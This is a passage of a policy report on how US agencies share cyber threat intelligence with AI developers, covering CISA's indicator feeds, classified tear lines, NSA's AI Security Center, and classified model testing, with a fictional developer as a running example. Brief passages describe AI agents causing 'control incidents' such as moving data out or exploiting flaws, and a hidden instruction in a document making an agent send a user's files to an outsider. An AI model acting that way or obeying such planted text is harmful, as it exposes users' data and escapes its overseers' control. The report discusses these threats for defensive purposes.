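CISA has accepted much of the criticism. Michael Duffy, then its associate director, wrote that AIS had originally put speed first but that defenders now "value context, precision, and tailored insights over volume and velocity alone". His *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* announced a new platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, that would bring CISA's feeds together and give agencies and some other users one place to see threat data from CISA's partners and commercial suppliers. CISA would modernize AIS alongside it.

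The change has been slow. In 2024, CISA expected to finish evaluating AIS by July 2025. In September 2025, it told auditors that it had no immediate plans to close AIS and gave June 30, 2026 as the date for evaluating the program's costs and benefits. GovCon Wire, which covers government contracting, reported that CISA also planned to award a $50 million to $100 million contract for the new platform by the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

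In October 2026, CISA set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities as it rebuilt after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut stakeholder engagement (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget*), which could make it harder to fix the poor outreach that the auditors criticized.

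### A warning that exposed an intruder

The FBI gave a more useful kind of warning in November 2023, when it phoned the general manager of the public power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, to say that the utility's network had been compromised. The intruders belonged to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that breaks into American infrastructure. The security firm Dragos, which worked with the utility, later reported that the intruders had been inside the network for more than 300 days. The utility investigated with outside help and changed its network to shut them out.

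A list of indicators would probably have helped much less. Volt Typhoon uses administration tools already on a victim's computers, so it leaves few malicious files to list. It also routes its traffic through hijacked home and office routers, so its IP addresses can look like those of ordinary households.

A general warning had not been enough either. In May 2023, American agencies and their allies published a joint advisory on the group, with examples of the commands it used. The intruders were already in Littleton's network and remained for another six months. The advisory could help a security team with the time and records to search for those commands, but a small utility may have neither. Littleton learned from the phone call that it was a victim, and its staff did not need a security clearance to act on that information.

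This one case, in which the warning came late, shows that a government tip can help a company remove a state-backed intruder, but not how often that happens. The nearest example in the DHS Office of Inspector General's 2022 audit is less direct. After attackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds' widely used network software, shared indicators helped CISA and a military cyber unit analyze the malware and trace its origins. That may have helped prevent later attacks, but the auditors did not identify a company that found or removed an intruder as a result.

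### What volume counts can show

Counts of items and participants can show whether a system is running and how much it depends on a few suppliers. Auditors noticed the effect of the federal agency's departure from these counts. But the counts do not show how many items were new, were used by a defender, or stopped an attack.

Cost per item can be a misleading measure of AIS's efficiency. If the program cost $12 million in both 2023 and 2024, its cost per item fell from about $11 to just over $1, but almost all of that drop came from one company connecting its customers' data.

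Officials told the DHS Office of Inspector General that CISA's systems were "not designed for, or meant to, capture the usefulness or usage" of indicators. GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director develop outcome measures, but the office disagreed, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site.

Prevention is hard to measure. If Larkfield blocks an address and no attack follows, the warning may have worked, or the attacker may never have planned to use that address. Even a blocked login does not prove that the intruder would otherwise have succeeded.

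Some simpler measures are possible. CISA could record how much time passes between the discovery of a threat and the warning. Subscribers could report how many indicators matched something in their records, and how many of those matches were false alarms. They could also say whether they already had the same information from a commercial supplier. These measures would show whether the warnings had a reasonable chance of preventing a theft, but would not prove that sharing had prevented one.

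### Which findings apply to AI developers

Several of AIS's problems should matter less to AI developers. These companies can afford engineers to connect to a feed and analysts to sort it, so the technical barriers that stop a small company should not stop them. They are also few enough that an agency could recruit each one directly.

Other problems could be worse in an exchange with only a handful of members, which could lose much of its information if one developer withdrew. Removing the sender's name would also protect a company less, because the other developers may be able to guess which company sent a report about an attack on a particular kind of training system. A company that expects to be recognized may send less.

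Skilled staff cannot make up for missing or late intelligence about an attacker's plans. AIS also lacks industry-specific collections, so a developer would have to search a general feed for the few items that concern AI companies.

The developers would also have to supply information. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued for more sharing with government and pointed out that Anthropic's own monitoring had uncovered a cyberattack that relied heavily on the company's AI.

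Results should be easier to measure in a small group. An agency could ask every developer when each warning arrived, whether it matched anything in the company's records, and what the security team changed because of it.

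## How classified intelligence reaches companies, and where it stops

Companies rarely learn from Automated Indicator Sharing who an attacker is or what it plans to do next. When the government knows, the details are often in a classified report. American agencies classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its release could damage national security. They further restrict sensitive compartmented information, which includes much of what they learn by intercepting communications. Only people approved for the particular category may read it, and only in specially protected rooms. Few employees of AI companies have such approval, so an agency usually has to remove the secret parts of a warning before passing it to them.

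### From an intercepted message to a tear line

Suppose engineers at Corvane, a supplier that is also fictional, log in remotely to maintain Larkfield's servers. The NSA intercepts a message from a foreign intelligence officer to his superior. The officer says his team has been using a stolen Corvane account since March and will move into Larkfield's network in two weeks. He names the account and gives the address of the server his team connects from.

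The NSA classifies its report as Top Secret and marks it ORCON, short for "originator controlled". Any other agency that receives the report then needs the NSA's permission to pass it on, so an FBI agent who reads it isn't free to call Larkfield's head of security about it. The agency that writes a report also chooses its classification. *ICD 710*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires the lowest appropriate level, but the agency decides which level that is and handles requests to lower it under its own procedures. Getting the NSA's permission takes time, and Larkfield has only two weeks.

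The NSA has good reason to hesitate, because few people know about the stolen account. If Corvane closes it the next morning, the foreign service may conclude that someone is reading its messages and change how it communicates. The NSA could then miss the service's next operation, perhaps against another AI developer. The NSA is most likely to remove the account, the server and the date, which would help Larkfield most but would also do the most to expose the source.

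What remains is the tear line. Under ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a directive from 2012, a tear line must give the substance of the original report and agree with its facts and judgments, without identifying sources, methods or other operational details. It may still be classified, at a lower level than the original. The NSA's report might lead to two of them:

| Version | What it might say | Who could read it |
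|---|---|---|
| Original, Top Secret | A named foreign service has used a named Corvane account since March and will enter Larkfield's network in two weeks, according to an intercepted message | Approved staff at agencies the NSA allows |
| Tear line, Secret | A state actor has access to Corvane's remote-support system and is interested in its AI customers | People with a Secret clearance and a need to know, including any at Larkfield |
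| Tear line, unclassified | Foreign actors may be using suppliers' remote-support tools to reach AI companies; the source is potentially credible | Larkfield's whole security team |

Agencies must issue a tear line with any ORCON report that contains threat information, except for certain products such as the President's Daily Brief. If the information is unevaluated and identifies a specific American target, the tear line must be unclassified. Even under these rules, which appear to favor Larkfield, the NSA could release only a sentence too vague to act on. Agencies may leave eight kinds of information out of a tear line, including counterintelligence information and sensitive compartmented information, and an intercepted message about a spying operation is probably both.

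Another intelligence agency can ask for a more useful version. ODNI generally allows seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. An urgent request must involve an imminent threat to Americans or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. An agency that refuses must explain why, and the requester can appeal to that agency's head. If the agencies still disagree, their heads can take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. Larkfield can't start this process because it doesn't know the report exists, so it depends on an official who has seen the report and knows that Corvane's engineers can log in to an AI developer's servers.

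### The cleared reader and the secure room

An agency may agree to release an indicator but have trouble moving it off a classified system. Seven inspectors general reviewed sharing in 2021 and 2022 for the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023). Officials at the Commerce, Justice and Defense Departments told them that agencies lacked a way to transfer indicators from classified systems to unclassified ones. Indicators that stay on a classified network can't help protect an ordinary company's computers. GAO noted in 2025 that CISA and other agencies planned to make it easier to declassify and distribute the unclassified parts of such indicators.

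If the NSA releases only the Secret version, Larkfield needs an employee with a clearance and somewhere to read the report. Mitch and colleagues point out that clearances allow closer collaboration but limit whom the reader can tell. The most sensitive material also requires access to a special facility. Google already handles classified data, but newer AI companies may lack both cleared staff and secure rooms. Larkfield's head of security might have to read the report in a government building and leave her notes there. She couldn't then explain the threat to the engineers who know how Corvane's connection works.

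She may also face limits on how she uses the information. Agencies must respect an originator's instructions on how recipients use downgraded information, according to ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ's *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016). The NSA might let Larkfield watch Corvane's connection but forbid it to cut the connection or warn Corvane. Even loading the server's address into a commercial security tool could reveal it to the tool's maker.

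One way around this would be to make every supplier reset its passwords, as if for a routine review. That could lock out the intruder without singling out Corvane. But it would take more work than closing one account, and the intruder would still be inside Corvane's systems, without its other customers knowing.

### Unclassified reports and temporary access

President Obama's Executive Order 13636 of February 2013 addressed part of this problem by making it government policy "to ensure the timely production of unclassified reports of cyber threats" that identify a specific target in the United States. Larkfield and Corvane are both targets of this kind. The FBI's call to the utility in Littleton was this kind of warning.

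The policy did not remove the earlier obstacles. ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ describe it as a commitment to make "every reasonable effort", and their procedures kept the rules protecting sources and originators. Ten years after the order, 13 of the 21 organizations that GAO consulted named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a challenge. Only limited funding and resources came up as often. Nine of the 13 were federal agencies and four were outside organizations, so the complaint was about as common inside government as outside.

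A read-in is a briefing that gives someone access to particular classified information. The FBI can arrange one for a company that is a victim or likely target of a threat, by giving its staff temporary clearances after a shortened background check. The staff can then see the technical indicators for that threat, often with a briefing on why it is serious. In some emergencies, agency heads can disclose classified information to people who would not normally qualify, if there is an imminent threat to life or the disclosure helps defend the homeland. An official using this power for Larkfield would have to argue that stealing an AI model threatens the homeland.

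The FBI authorized 39 clearances in 2021 and 31 in 2022 for sharing cyber threat information with the private sector, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. DHS authorized 236 and 506 in those years through its own programs. These are very few for the whole American economy, but 30 clearances would be enough for five people at each of six AI developers, so the number of clearances limits this industry less than it limits water utilities or hospitals. Even after a read-in, Larkfield's head of security cannot brief her uncleared engineers, and the NSA's limits on what she may do still apply.

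### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program let companies benefit from classified indicators without seeing them. The government gave the indicators to approved internet and security companies, which used them to filter their customers' traffic. The Department of Defense offered an early version to its contractors. DHS took over the program in February 2013, when Executive Order 13636 expanded it to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. DHS later opened it to any US-based organization.

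An indicator passed through several hands:

1. A government agency gave DHS an indicator, such as a web domain that a foreign service used.
2. DHS analysts checked its relevance and looked for personal information, by hand.
3. DHS sent it to the providers over a classified connection.
4. The providers blocked their customers' access to the domain, filtered out matching emails or searched traffic records for signs of an attack and alerted the customer.
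5. If the customer agreed, the provider could send DHS limited, anonymized information about what it had found.

Few companies joined at first. The program had 40 critical infrastructure participants by May 2014, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014). That March, it reached only the defense, energy and communications sectors. Two providers were operating, and DHS had added none since taking over the program. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or to use the indicators on their own networks, but most lacked the required security, and vetting a company could take eight months. The auditors also blamed weak outreach. DHS relied mainly on the providers to find customers, but the providers had little incentive to invest without more customers.

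The quality of the indicators was also a problem. DHS sent out 50 to 60 at a time, three times a week. One of the two providers told the auditors that some were redundant and that most of the information was unclassified and available from other sources. DHS could not check whether the indicators were accurate or unique to the program. But a user quoted in a DHS promotional brief said that data often arrived within a day of a report and had recently covered two zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet.

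CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2021) listed three providers, only one more than in 2014. It described the program as the only commercially available service that used classified threat information to protect networks. The inspectors general found that CISA was still sharing classified indicators under the program's rules in 2021 and 2022. CISA's page on the program, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, is now in the agency's archive of outdated material. This suggests that the program has ended, but the page gives no closing date or reason. CISA (2025) listed energy, water, communications, healthcare and transportation, but not AI, as the target sectors for its newer shared security services for critical infrastructure.

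The program would have helped Larkfield only if Corvane had joined. Corvane's provider could have watched for connections from the foreign server and raised an alert, but Larkfield's provider would have seen only an ordinary login from Corvane, a trusted supplier. Filtering can also reveal a secret, because an attacker whose domain stops working for one provider's customers may guess why. Agencies therefore had some reason to keep their most sensitive indicators out of the program, which might help explain why a provider found so little new in it.

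### Secret tests of a developer's own model

Since June 2026, the government has also planned to hold classified information about the AI companies' own products. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it, after consulting other officials. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the government to decide what developers learn.

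The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorize a licensing requirement.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If a test requires a model to break into a computer through a flaw known only to the NSA, publishing the test would reveal the flaw. Developers might also train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, making the scores less informative. The case for keeping the results secret is weaker, because a developer could learn that its model is good at finding flaws without learning which flaws the test used.

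Suppose the NSA tells Larkfield only that its new model is covered. Larkfield can still postpone a wide release, watch more closely for customers who ask for attack code, and strengthen the protection of the model's weights. It can also compare the result with its own tests. If those tests found the model mediocre at hacking, the government's testers may have given the model better tools or more time, and Larkfield could repeat its tests with both.

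But Larkfield can't check the government's test for mistakes. For example, the testers might have left the solution in a file that the model could read, which would make the model look more capable than it is. Larkfield also doesn't know whether the model passed the threshold narrowly or easily, or which skill put it over the threshold. If Larkfield retrains the model to refuse certain requests, it has to submit the model again to learn whether the result has changed. A cleared employee might see more detail but couldn't share it with uncleared engineers. The order contains no appeal process and creates no right that Larkfield could enforce in court.

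A result below the threshold would also be hard to use, because Larkfield couldn't tell customers what the model had passed, and the government could later change the threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the secrecy could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, suggested in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) that taking part might become nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that declined could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

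The government could treat test results like intelligence reports and write a tear line for them. It could tell Larkfield which skill crossed the threshold, by roughly how much, and what tools the model had, while keeping the tasks secret. The order allows this but doesn't require it. One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it doesn't instruct any agency to warn a developer that a foreign service is targeting it.

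### Is over-classification the main obstacle?

Many officials think agencies classify too much. Defense Department and ODNI officials told the inspectors general that over-classification made threat information difficult to share. Treasury officials said the effort of declassifying indicators and moving them to unclassified systems could significantly delay or even halt their analysis.

The inspectors general also tested examples of indicators and defensive measures from ODNI, the Defense Department and DHS, and found them properly classified. This is limited evidence against over-classification, because the auditors checked whether each document's markings were consistent with its sources. A document would still pass if an agency had classified a source too highly and an analyst copied its marking.

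The opposing argument is that looser classification would achieve little because most useful intelligence is either already available or too sensitive to release. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services offers some support for this. Its providers could receive secret indicators, but one found that most of the information was available elsewhere. Similarly, many defense contractors have cleared staff and secure rooms, but the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center shared only five classified threat products with them in 2021 and 2022, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. Perhaps few warnings needed to be classified, or agencies were unwilling to release the best ones even to people with clearances.

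Both arguments overlook warnings that an agency could safely share after careful editing. The intercepted message about Corvane is too sensitive to release in full, but the advice "check Corvane's remote-support accounts for logins since March" would give Larkfield most of what it needs. It would not reveal an intercept, because a security firm or another victim could have discovered the same intrusion. Whether Larkfield receives that advice in time depends on how cautious the NSA is and how quickly it answers requests. Writing better tear lines sooner would help more than lowering the classification of whole reports. Agencies could test this by counting how many tear-line requests they refuse and how many days they take to fulfill the rest.

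### When only some companies hear

Classified briefings favor companies that already have cleared staff. Transportation Department officials told GAO that only infrastructure operators with cleared employees can attend certain agencies' classified briefings on cyber threats. The same could happen in AI. If Corvane also serves Google, an agency could brief Google on the intrusion within days while Larkfield waits for an unclassified version. Google would be better protected because it has cleared staff, even if the foreign service planned to attack Larkfield.

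Early access to models raises a similar problem. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get a covered model first. A partner could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before competitors could do the same. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners, as A&O Shearman noted, so a company left out would struggle to tell whether it was excluded for security reasons or out of favoritism.

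Agencies can defend some unequal treatment of companies, because each additional reader makes a leak more likely and foreign services are trying to place people inside AI companies. It also makes sense to warn the company in most danger first, which in this case is Larkfield, since the intercepted message names it as the next target. The clearances Google employees already hold would not justify choosing Google over Larkfield, particularly when the FBI can arrange temporary access for someone at Larkfield.

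## The National Security Agency's AI security center

The National Security Agency is the agency most likely to intercept a message like the one about Corvane. It also has a unit for protecting AI systems, the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced the center on September 28, 2023, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center* reported that an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. Sabotage gets less attention than theft, but a saboteur who altered Larkfield's training data might make its model write insecure code for particular customers.

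Nakasone called the center the NSA's "focal point for leveraging foreign intelligence insights" on AI security, Breaking Defense reported. It would help develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, with the goal of secure AI use in national security systems and the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the military). On that wording, frontier developers matter mainly as suppliers. His successor, General Timothy Haugh, came closer to the developers' own concerns in September 2024, when he spoke of protecting intellectual property as well as defending models, according to the U.S. Air Force.

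The AI security center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already worked with private companies and foreign partners. The AI security center therefore started with industry contacts and with colleagues who were used to discussing threats outside classified settings.

Congress gave the center a basis in law in December 2024, more than a year after it was created, when the annual defense act ordered the NSA's director to establish it within 90 days. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, an archived copy of the text, lists two specific functions: writing guidance against attempts to manipulate AI systems or extract information about them, and promoting secure use of AI among defense contractors and managers of national security systems. Sharing intelligence with AI developers is not listed, so it depends on the director, who may add other functions. The director can't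 close the center before December 2027 and must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the reasons at least six months before closing it.

### The new name

At the end of September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump has called the new term "much more accurate", but some agencies still use the old one, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

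The NSA renamed the center the Super Intelligence Security Center in October 2026. The website menu on an October 1 announcement from the NSA (2026) still had the old name, and an October 20 announcement used the new one.

There is no sign that the mission changed with the name. The order covers websites, reports and other official documents but does not change existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Under the law, the unit is therefore still the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, with the functions Congress gave it in 2024.

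### How the Collaboration Center works with companies

The NSA founded the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in December 2020 to protect defense contractors from foreign hackers, according to AFCEA, an association for defense communications and electronics. It had fewer than ten partners at the start and more than 100 a year later. By May 2024, more than 1,000 had signed up for its services, according to the NSA (2024). They ranged from small contractors to providers large enough to protect billions of devices.

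Much of this growth probably came from the free services, which the NSA offers to any company that has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information:

- Protective DNS blocks connections to malicious internet domains.
- Attack surface management looks at a company's internet-facing systems as an attacker would and finds weaknesses to fix.
- Automated penetration testing attacks a company's internal network to find ways in, then recommends fixes.
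- Threat intelligence collaboration gives a company access to NSA information about attackers.

Larkfield would qualify if it sold its model to the Defense Department. It might still hesitate to use some of the services, because the operator of a protective DNS service can see which domains a customer's computers look up, and a penetration test produces a list of the customer's weaknesses.

The NSA also has closer partnerships, in which its analysts work with a company's staff on a particular threat. Jami Wise, deputy chief of the agency's China Strategy Center, described one case at a conference in September 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). The NSA knew that attackers were targeting a specific capability that a partner company offered. It bought one of the devices and had its experts examine it, while also working with four industry partners to try to reduce the threat and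 fix the weakness.

In this case the NSA did more than share the indicator feeds and tear lines described in earlier sections. It started from intelligence about a target, added its own technical work and brought in companies that could act on the result. Wise did not say how long this work took or whether the attackers had already broken in anywhere.

These exchanges usually have to leave out classified details. The NSA describes the Collaboration Center as sharing its insights "in an unclassified setting", which lets a company's ordinary engineers take part. But someone must first remove whatever would reveal a source, which causes the same delays that affect tear lines.

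In return, the agency gets information it can't intercept. Kristina Walter, the Collaboration Center's chief, has said that industry is "just as important in painting our threat pictures" as other parts of the government. Suppose the NSA knows the address of a server that a foreign hacking team uses, and Larkfield finds that someone at that address has been asking its model to rewrite malicious code. Each would need the other's information, the NSA to learn what the team is building and Larkfield to learn who its customer is.

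Larkfield's lawyers would still want the company to send the indicator to CISA first, to keep the 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits. They would be as cautious about giving the customer's chats to the NSA as to the FBI.

### The partnerships with AI companies

Walter told The Washington Times in 2024 that her team was forming a smaller number of partnerships with key AI companies. "We're really focused on quality over quantity there," she said. The agency was choosing companies by their likely effect on national security. This approach suits the industry because a few developers run the most capable models, and one of them can cut off a hacking group's accounts everywhere at once.

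Walter would not name the companies. Nakasone had joined OpenAI's board that year, but she said her team had not dealt with him as a board member. She also said the team planned to publish joint advisories with AI companies.

Two years later, the membership was still not public. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June 2026 directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. Officials have since confirmed that the NSA is talking to the main developers but have not said which ones receive threat intelligence, how many people the center employs or how many warnings it has sent.

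The center's place within the agency is also uncertain. In September 2026, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, began replacing the agency's directorates with five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and another for AI. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) cites sources as saying that the mission centers should be fully operational by January. It was unclear what would happen to the Collaboration Center. In October, the NSA's website still listed the AI security center as part of the Collaboration Center.

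A move to the AI mission center could bring the unit closer to the NSA's experts on models. It could also separate the unit from the staff who know the companies, and put it under a chief with other priorities, such as getting new models to the agency's analysts. Current and former officials told Matishak that the agency's leaders expect the rapid changes to "break things". Larkfield, for example, might lose the one analyst who knows how its systems work.

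### Public guidance and intelligence

The center's visible output is mostly guidance. Its first publication, in April 2024, advised organizations on how to safely run AI systems built by others. In May 2025, the NSA (2025) announced guidance on protecting the data used to train and operate AI. The guidance recommends digital signatures to verify changes to a dataset, records of where data came from, and trusted computing infrastructure. It also covers maliciously altered data and data drift, in which the data a system processes in use gradually becomes less like its training data.

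Both publications were mainly for the military, its contractors and the operators of national security systems. Six agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain put their names to the 2025 guidance, but no AI company did, so it was not the kind of joint publication with developers that Walter had described.

Later output has been more relevant to developers. In September 2026, the NSA joined the FBI and CISA in the advisory on Chinese distillation that Kelley covered. On October 20, the NSA (2026) and other agencies released ten practices for handling "control incidents" during AI training and testing. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend, such as moving sensitive data to an outside system or exploiting a flaw to gain access. Larkfield could use this advice to decide in advance who may shut down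 a test and whom to notify. The guidance extends the center's work beyond foreign spies, since the threat in such an incident may come from Larkfield's own model.

Guidance has advantages over intelligence. Anyone can read it without a clearance, and advice on signing datasets stays useful for years. But a developer with a good security team will already know much of it, and the team can't use it to decide where to look first. Larkfield's engineers might spend a month adding signatures to their training data while the intruder waits in Corvane's remote-support system. One sentence from the NSA about Corvane would help them more that month than all of the center's publications.

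The center's published guidance shows that it can write sound general advice and get allies to sign it. But the NSA has released no figures on how often the center passes on intelligence that only the agency could have collected, so there is little public evidence of whether it keeps its main promise.

### The Senate's proposed pilot program

The Senate Intelligence Committee has tried to make the exchange more formal. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee sent to the full Senate in May, would order the center to set up a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence with AI developers. The NSA could brief companies individually or in groups. It would have to write procedures for removing secrets from its reports. These procedures could include tear lines and greater use of cleared employees.

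The bill's definition of threat information fits AI companies much better than the 2015 Act's. It covers foreign adversaries' use of American models for hacking, influence campaigns or weapons design, as well as sabotage of training data. It also covers fraudulent access intended to extract a model's capabilities, which describes malicious distillation. The NSA could therefore warn Larkfield about the 3,000 coordinated accounts without anyone having to decide whether distillation is a cyberattack.

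Information that companies send back would be exempt from public-records laws and keep its trade-secret protection. But the pilot's provisions include neither an antitrust exemption nor a guarantee that courts will dismiss lawsuits. Larkfield would be safer receiving information under the pilot than supplying it.

Two of the conditions could leave out companies that need warnings. A participant must provide AI models or supporting infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A developer that refused all military work would be ineligible, even though a foreign service might want its model weights just as much. A participant would also need permission to share the intelligence with anyone outside the program and the intelligence agencies. If Corvane had no government business, Larkfield might learn about the stolen account and be unable to tell Corvane.

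To prevent favoritism, the bill would bar the NSA from choosing participants in a way that gave one a competitive advantage over another, or from excluding a company for its political views. Three months before the pilot ended, the agency would have to give Congress an unclassified report on how well it had worked, possibly with a classified annex. The report would be the first public assessment of the center's sharing, and the center itself would write it.

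The defense bill that House leaders had ready on December 8, 2026, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), included an intelligence authorization act. The bill is the pilot's most likely route into law, if the final version keeps it.

### "We want access to all the models"

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to every AI model and intended to use them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or receiving a model for security testing. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had provided an unreleased model.

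The agency was already experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. Officials said the agency was testing the defenses of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Anthropic had withheld the first version of Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability.

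The NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep working with Anthropic during a serious dispute between the company and the Defense Department, of which the NSA is part. The department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Later, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to a newer model during a separate dispute over export controls. The agency evidently needs Anthropic's products enough to work around its own department's dispute with the company. That gives it a practical reason to keep Anthropic secure, though it might also be reluctant to press a valued supplier about poor security.

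### The statement of December 8, 2026

The agency made its clearest public claim about protecting developers in a statement to Lotz on December 8, 2026. It said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the labs to "collectively defend against that threat". It added that the collaboration would let companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence".

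According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the statement appeared to be a response to reports that the NSA had pressed AI labs to pause cryptography research. The agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" but did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

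The claim about foreign services is credible, since it agrees with court cases, company filings and congressional testimony. It is also useful that the NSA counts people among the targets, because its published guidance deals mostly with data and systems. The claim about collaboration is harder to assess because the agency gave no example of a warning, named no company and described no intrusion that a developer had stopped with its help. The agency was also answering criticism, which gave it a reason to emphasize the most popular part of its dealings with the labs.

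### Conflicting roles

The NSA now has four roles that affect the same few companies. It warns them about spies, uses their models, and decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered" under the classified tests described in the previous section. It also breaks into foreign computers, often through flaws that the software's makers don't know about.

The last role conflicts most directly with the first. Suppose the NSA discovers that a hidden instruction in a document can make Larkfield's AI agent send its user's files to an outsider. If the NSA tells Larkfield, the company can protect all its customers. But if a foreign ministry uses the same agent, the NSA could keep quiet and use the flaw to read the ministry's files. Every other customer would then remain exposed, and a rival intelligence service might find the same flaw.

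This has happened with ordinary software. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and later published it online. Attackers then built the tool into WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals and many businesses. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

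The NSA also discloses some flaws to the software's makers. It says its Collaboration Center disclosed several in 2021, including five critical ones in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. This shows that the agency sometimes puts defense first, but not how often, because it doesn't list the flaws it keeps secret.

The government has a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Its current rules date from 2017, before AI agents existed in their present form. The Senate's intelligence bill would give the NSA 90 days to report on whether the process can handle weaknesses in AI systems, including ways to steal a model or defeat its safeguards. If it can't, and the weaknesses warrant this kind of review, the NSA would have to create a suitable process within another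 30 days. This would help Larkfield, although the NSA would be judging the rules and has the strongest interest of any agency in keeping such flaws secret.

Walter responds to the conflict by saying that the Collaboration Center's work with companies plays no part in offensive operations. She also told The Washington Times that the partnership is not the reason hostile states attack its partners, which "are being targeted whether they're working with us or not". This second point is persuasive in the case of frontier developers, because their models would attract spies anyway.

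Her first answer covers only her own center. The NSA's hacking unit is elsewhere in the agency and got back its old name, Tailored Access Operations, in July 2026. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* that Kosiba, who once worked there, led the change. Giving the unit a separate identity again may make it easier to keep developers' information away from its hackers. But the defenders and the hackers still answer to the same director, who also decides which models are covered. If Larkfield tells the center that its new model can break into a well-defended network, Larkfield can't be sure that this information will stay with the defenders.

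Civil-liberties critics worry more about the public than about the companies. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA in 2024 for records about its use of AI, arguing that people need to know how these tools affect their privacy and rights. When the NSA intercepts foreigners' messages, it also collects some of their exchanges with Americans, and a capable model could search and summarize far more of this material than human analysts can. The critics' case against secrecy also applies to the partnerships, because outsiders who don't know the terms can't tell whether a partnership involves customers' private conversations.

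Kosiba responds that a human will always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of models complies with the law. This promise concerns internal supervision, so it doesn't answer a complaint that outsiders can't see how the supervision works. Human checking could also become a formality if models produce more material than the staff can read. However, there is no public evidence that the center has obtained customers' chats through its partnerships, and the legal limits on disclosing them still apply.

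The Senate bill addresses privacy only lightly. It says the pilot would not authorize new collection of intelligence on Americans, and it requires the NSA to consult the civil-liberties officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That officer works within the intelligence community, and the bill doesn't require the NSA to follow the officer's advice.

Having a civilian agency such as CISA issue the warnings would separate them from espionage, but CISA would still depend on the NSA for intercepted messages and for permission to release them. Larkfield might trust CISA more but hear about Corvane later than it would from the NSA. A less drastic reform would keep the center at the NSA but require its staff to get a developer's consent before passing that developer's information to the hacking unit, the officials who judge models or the office that buys them. An outside inspector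 could then check the center's records without revealing any source.

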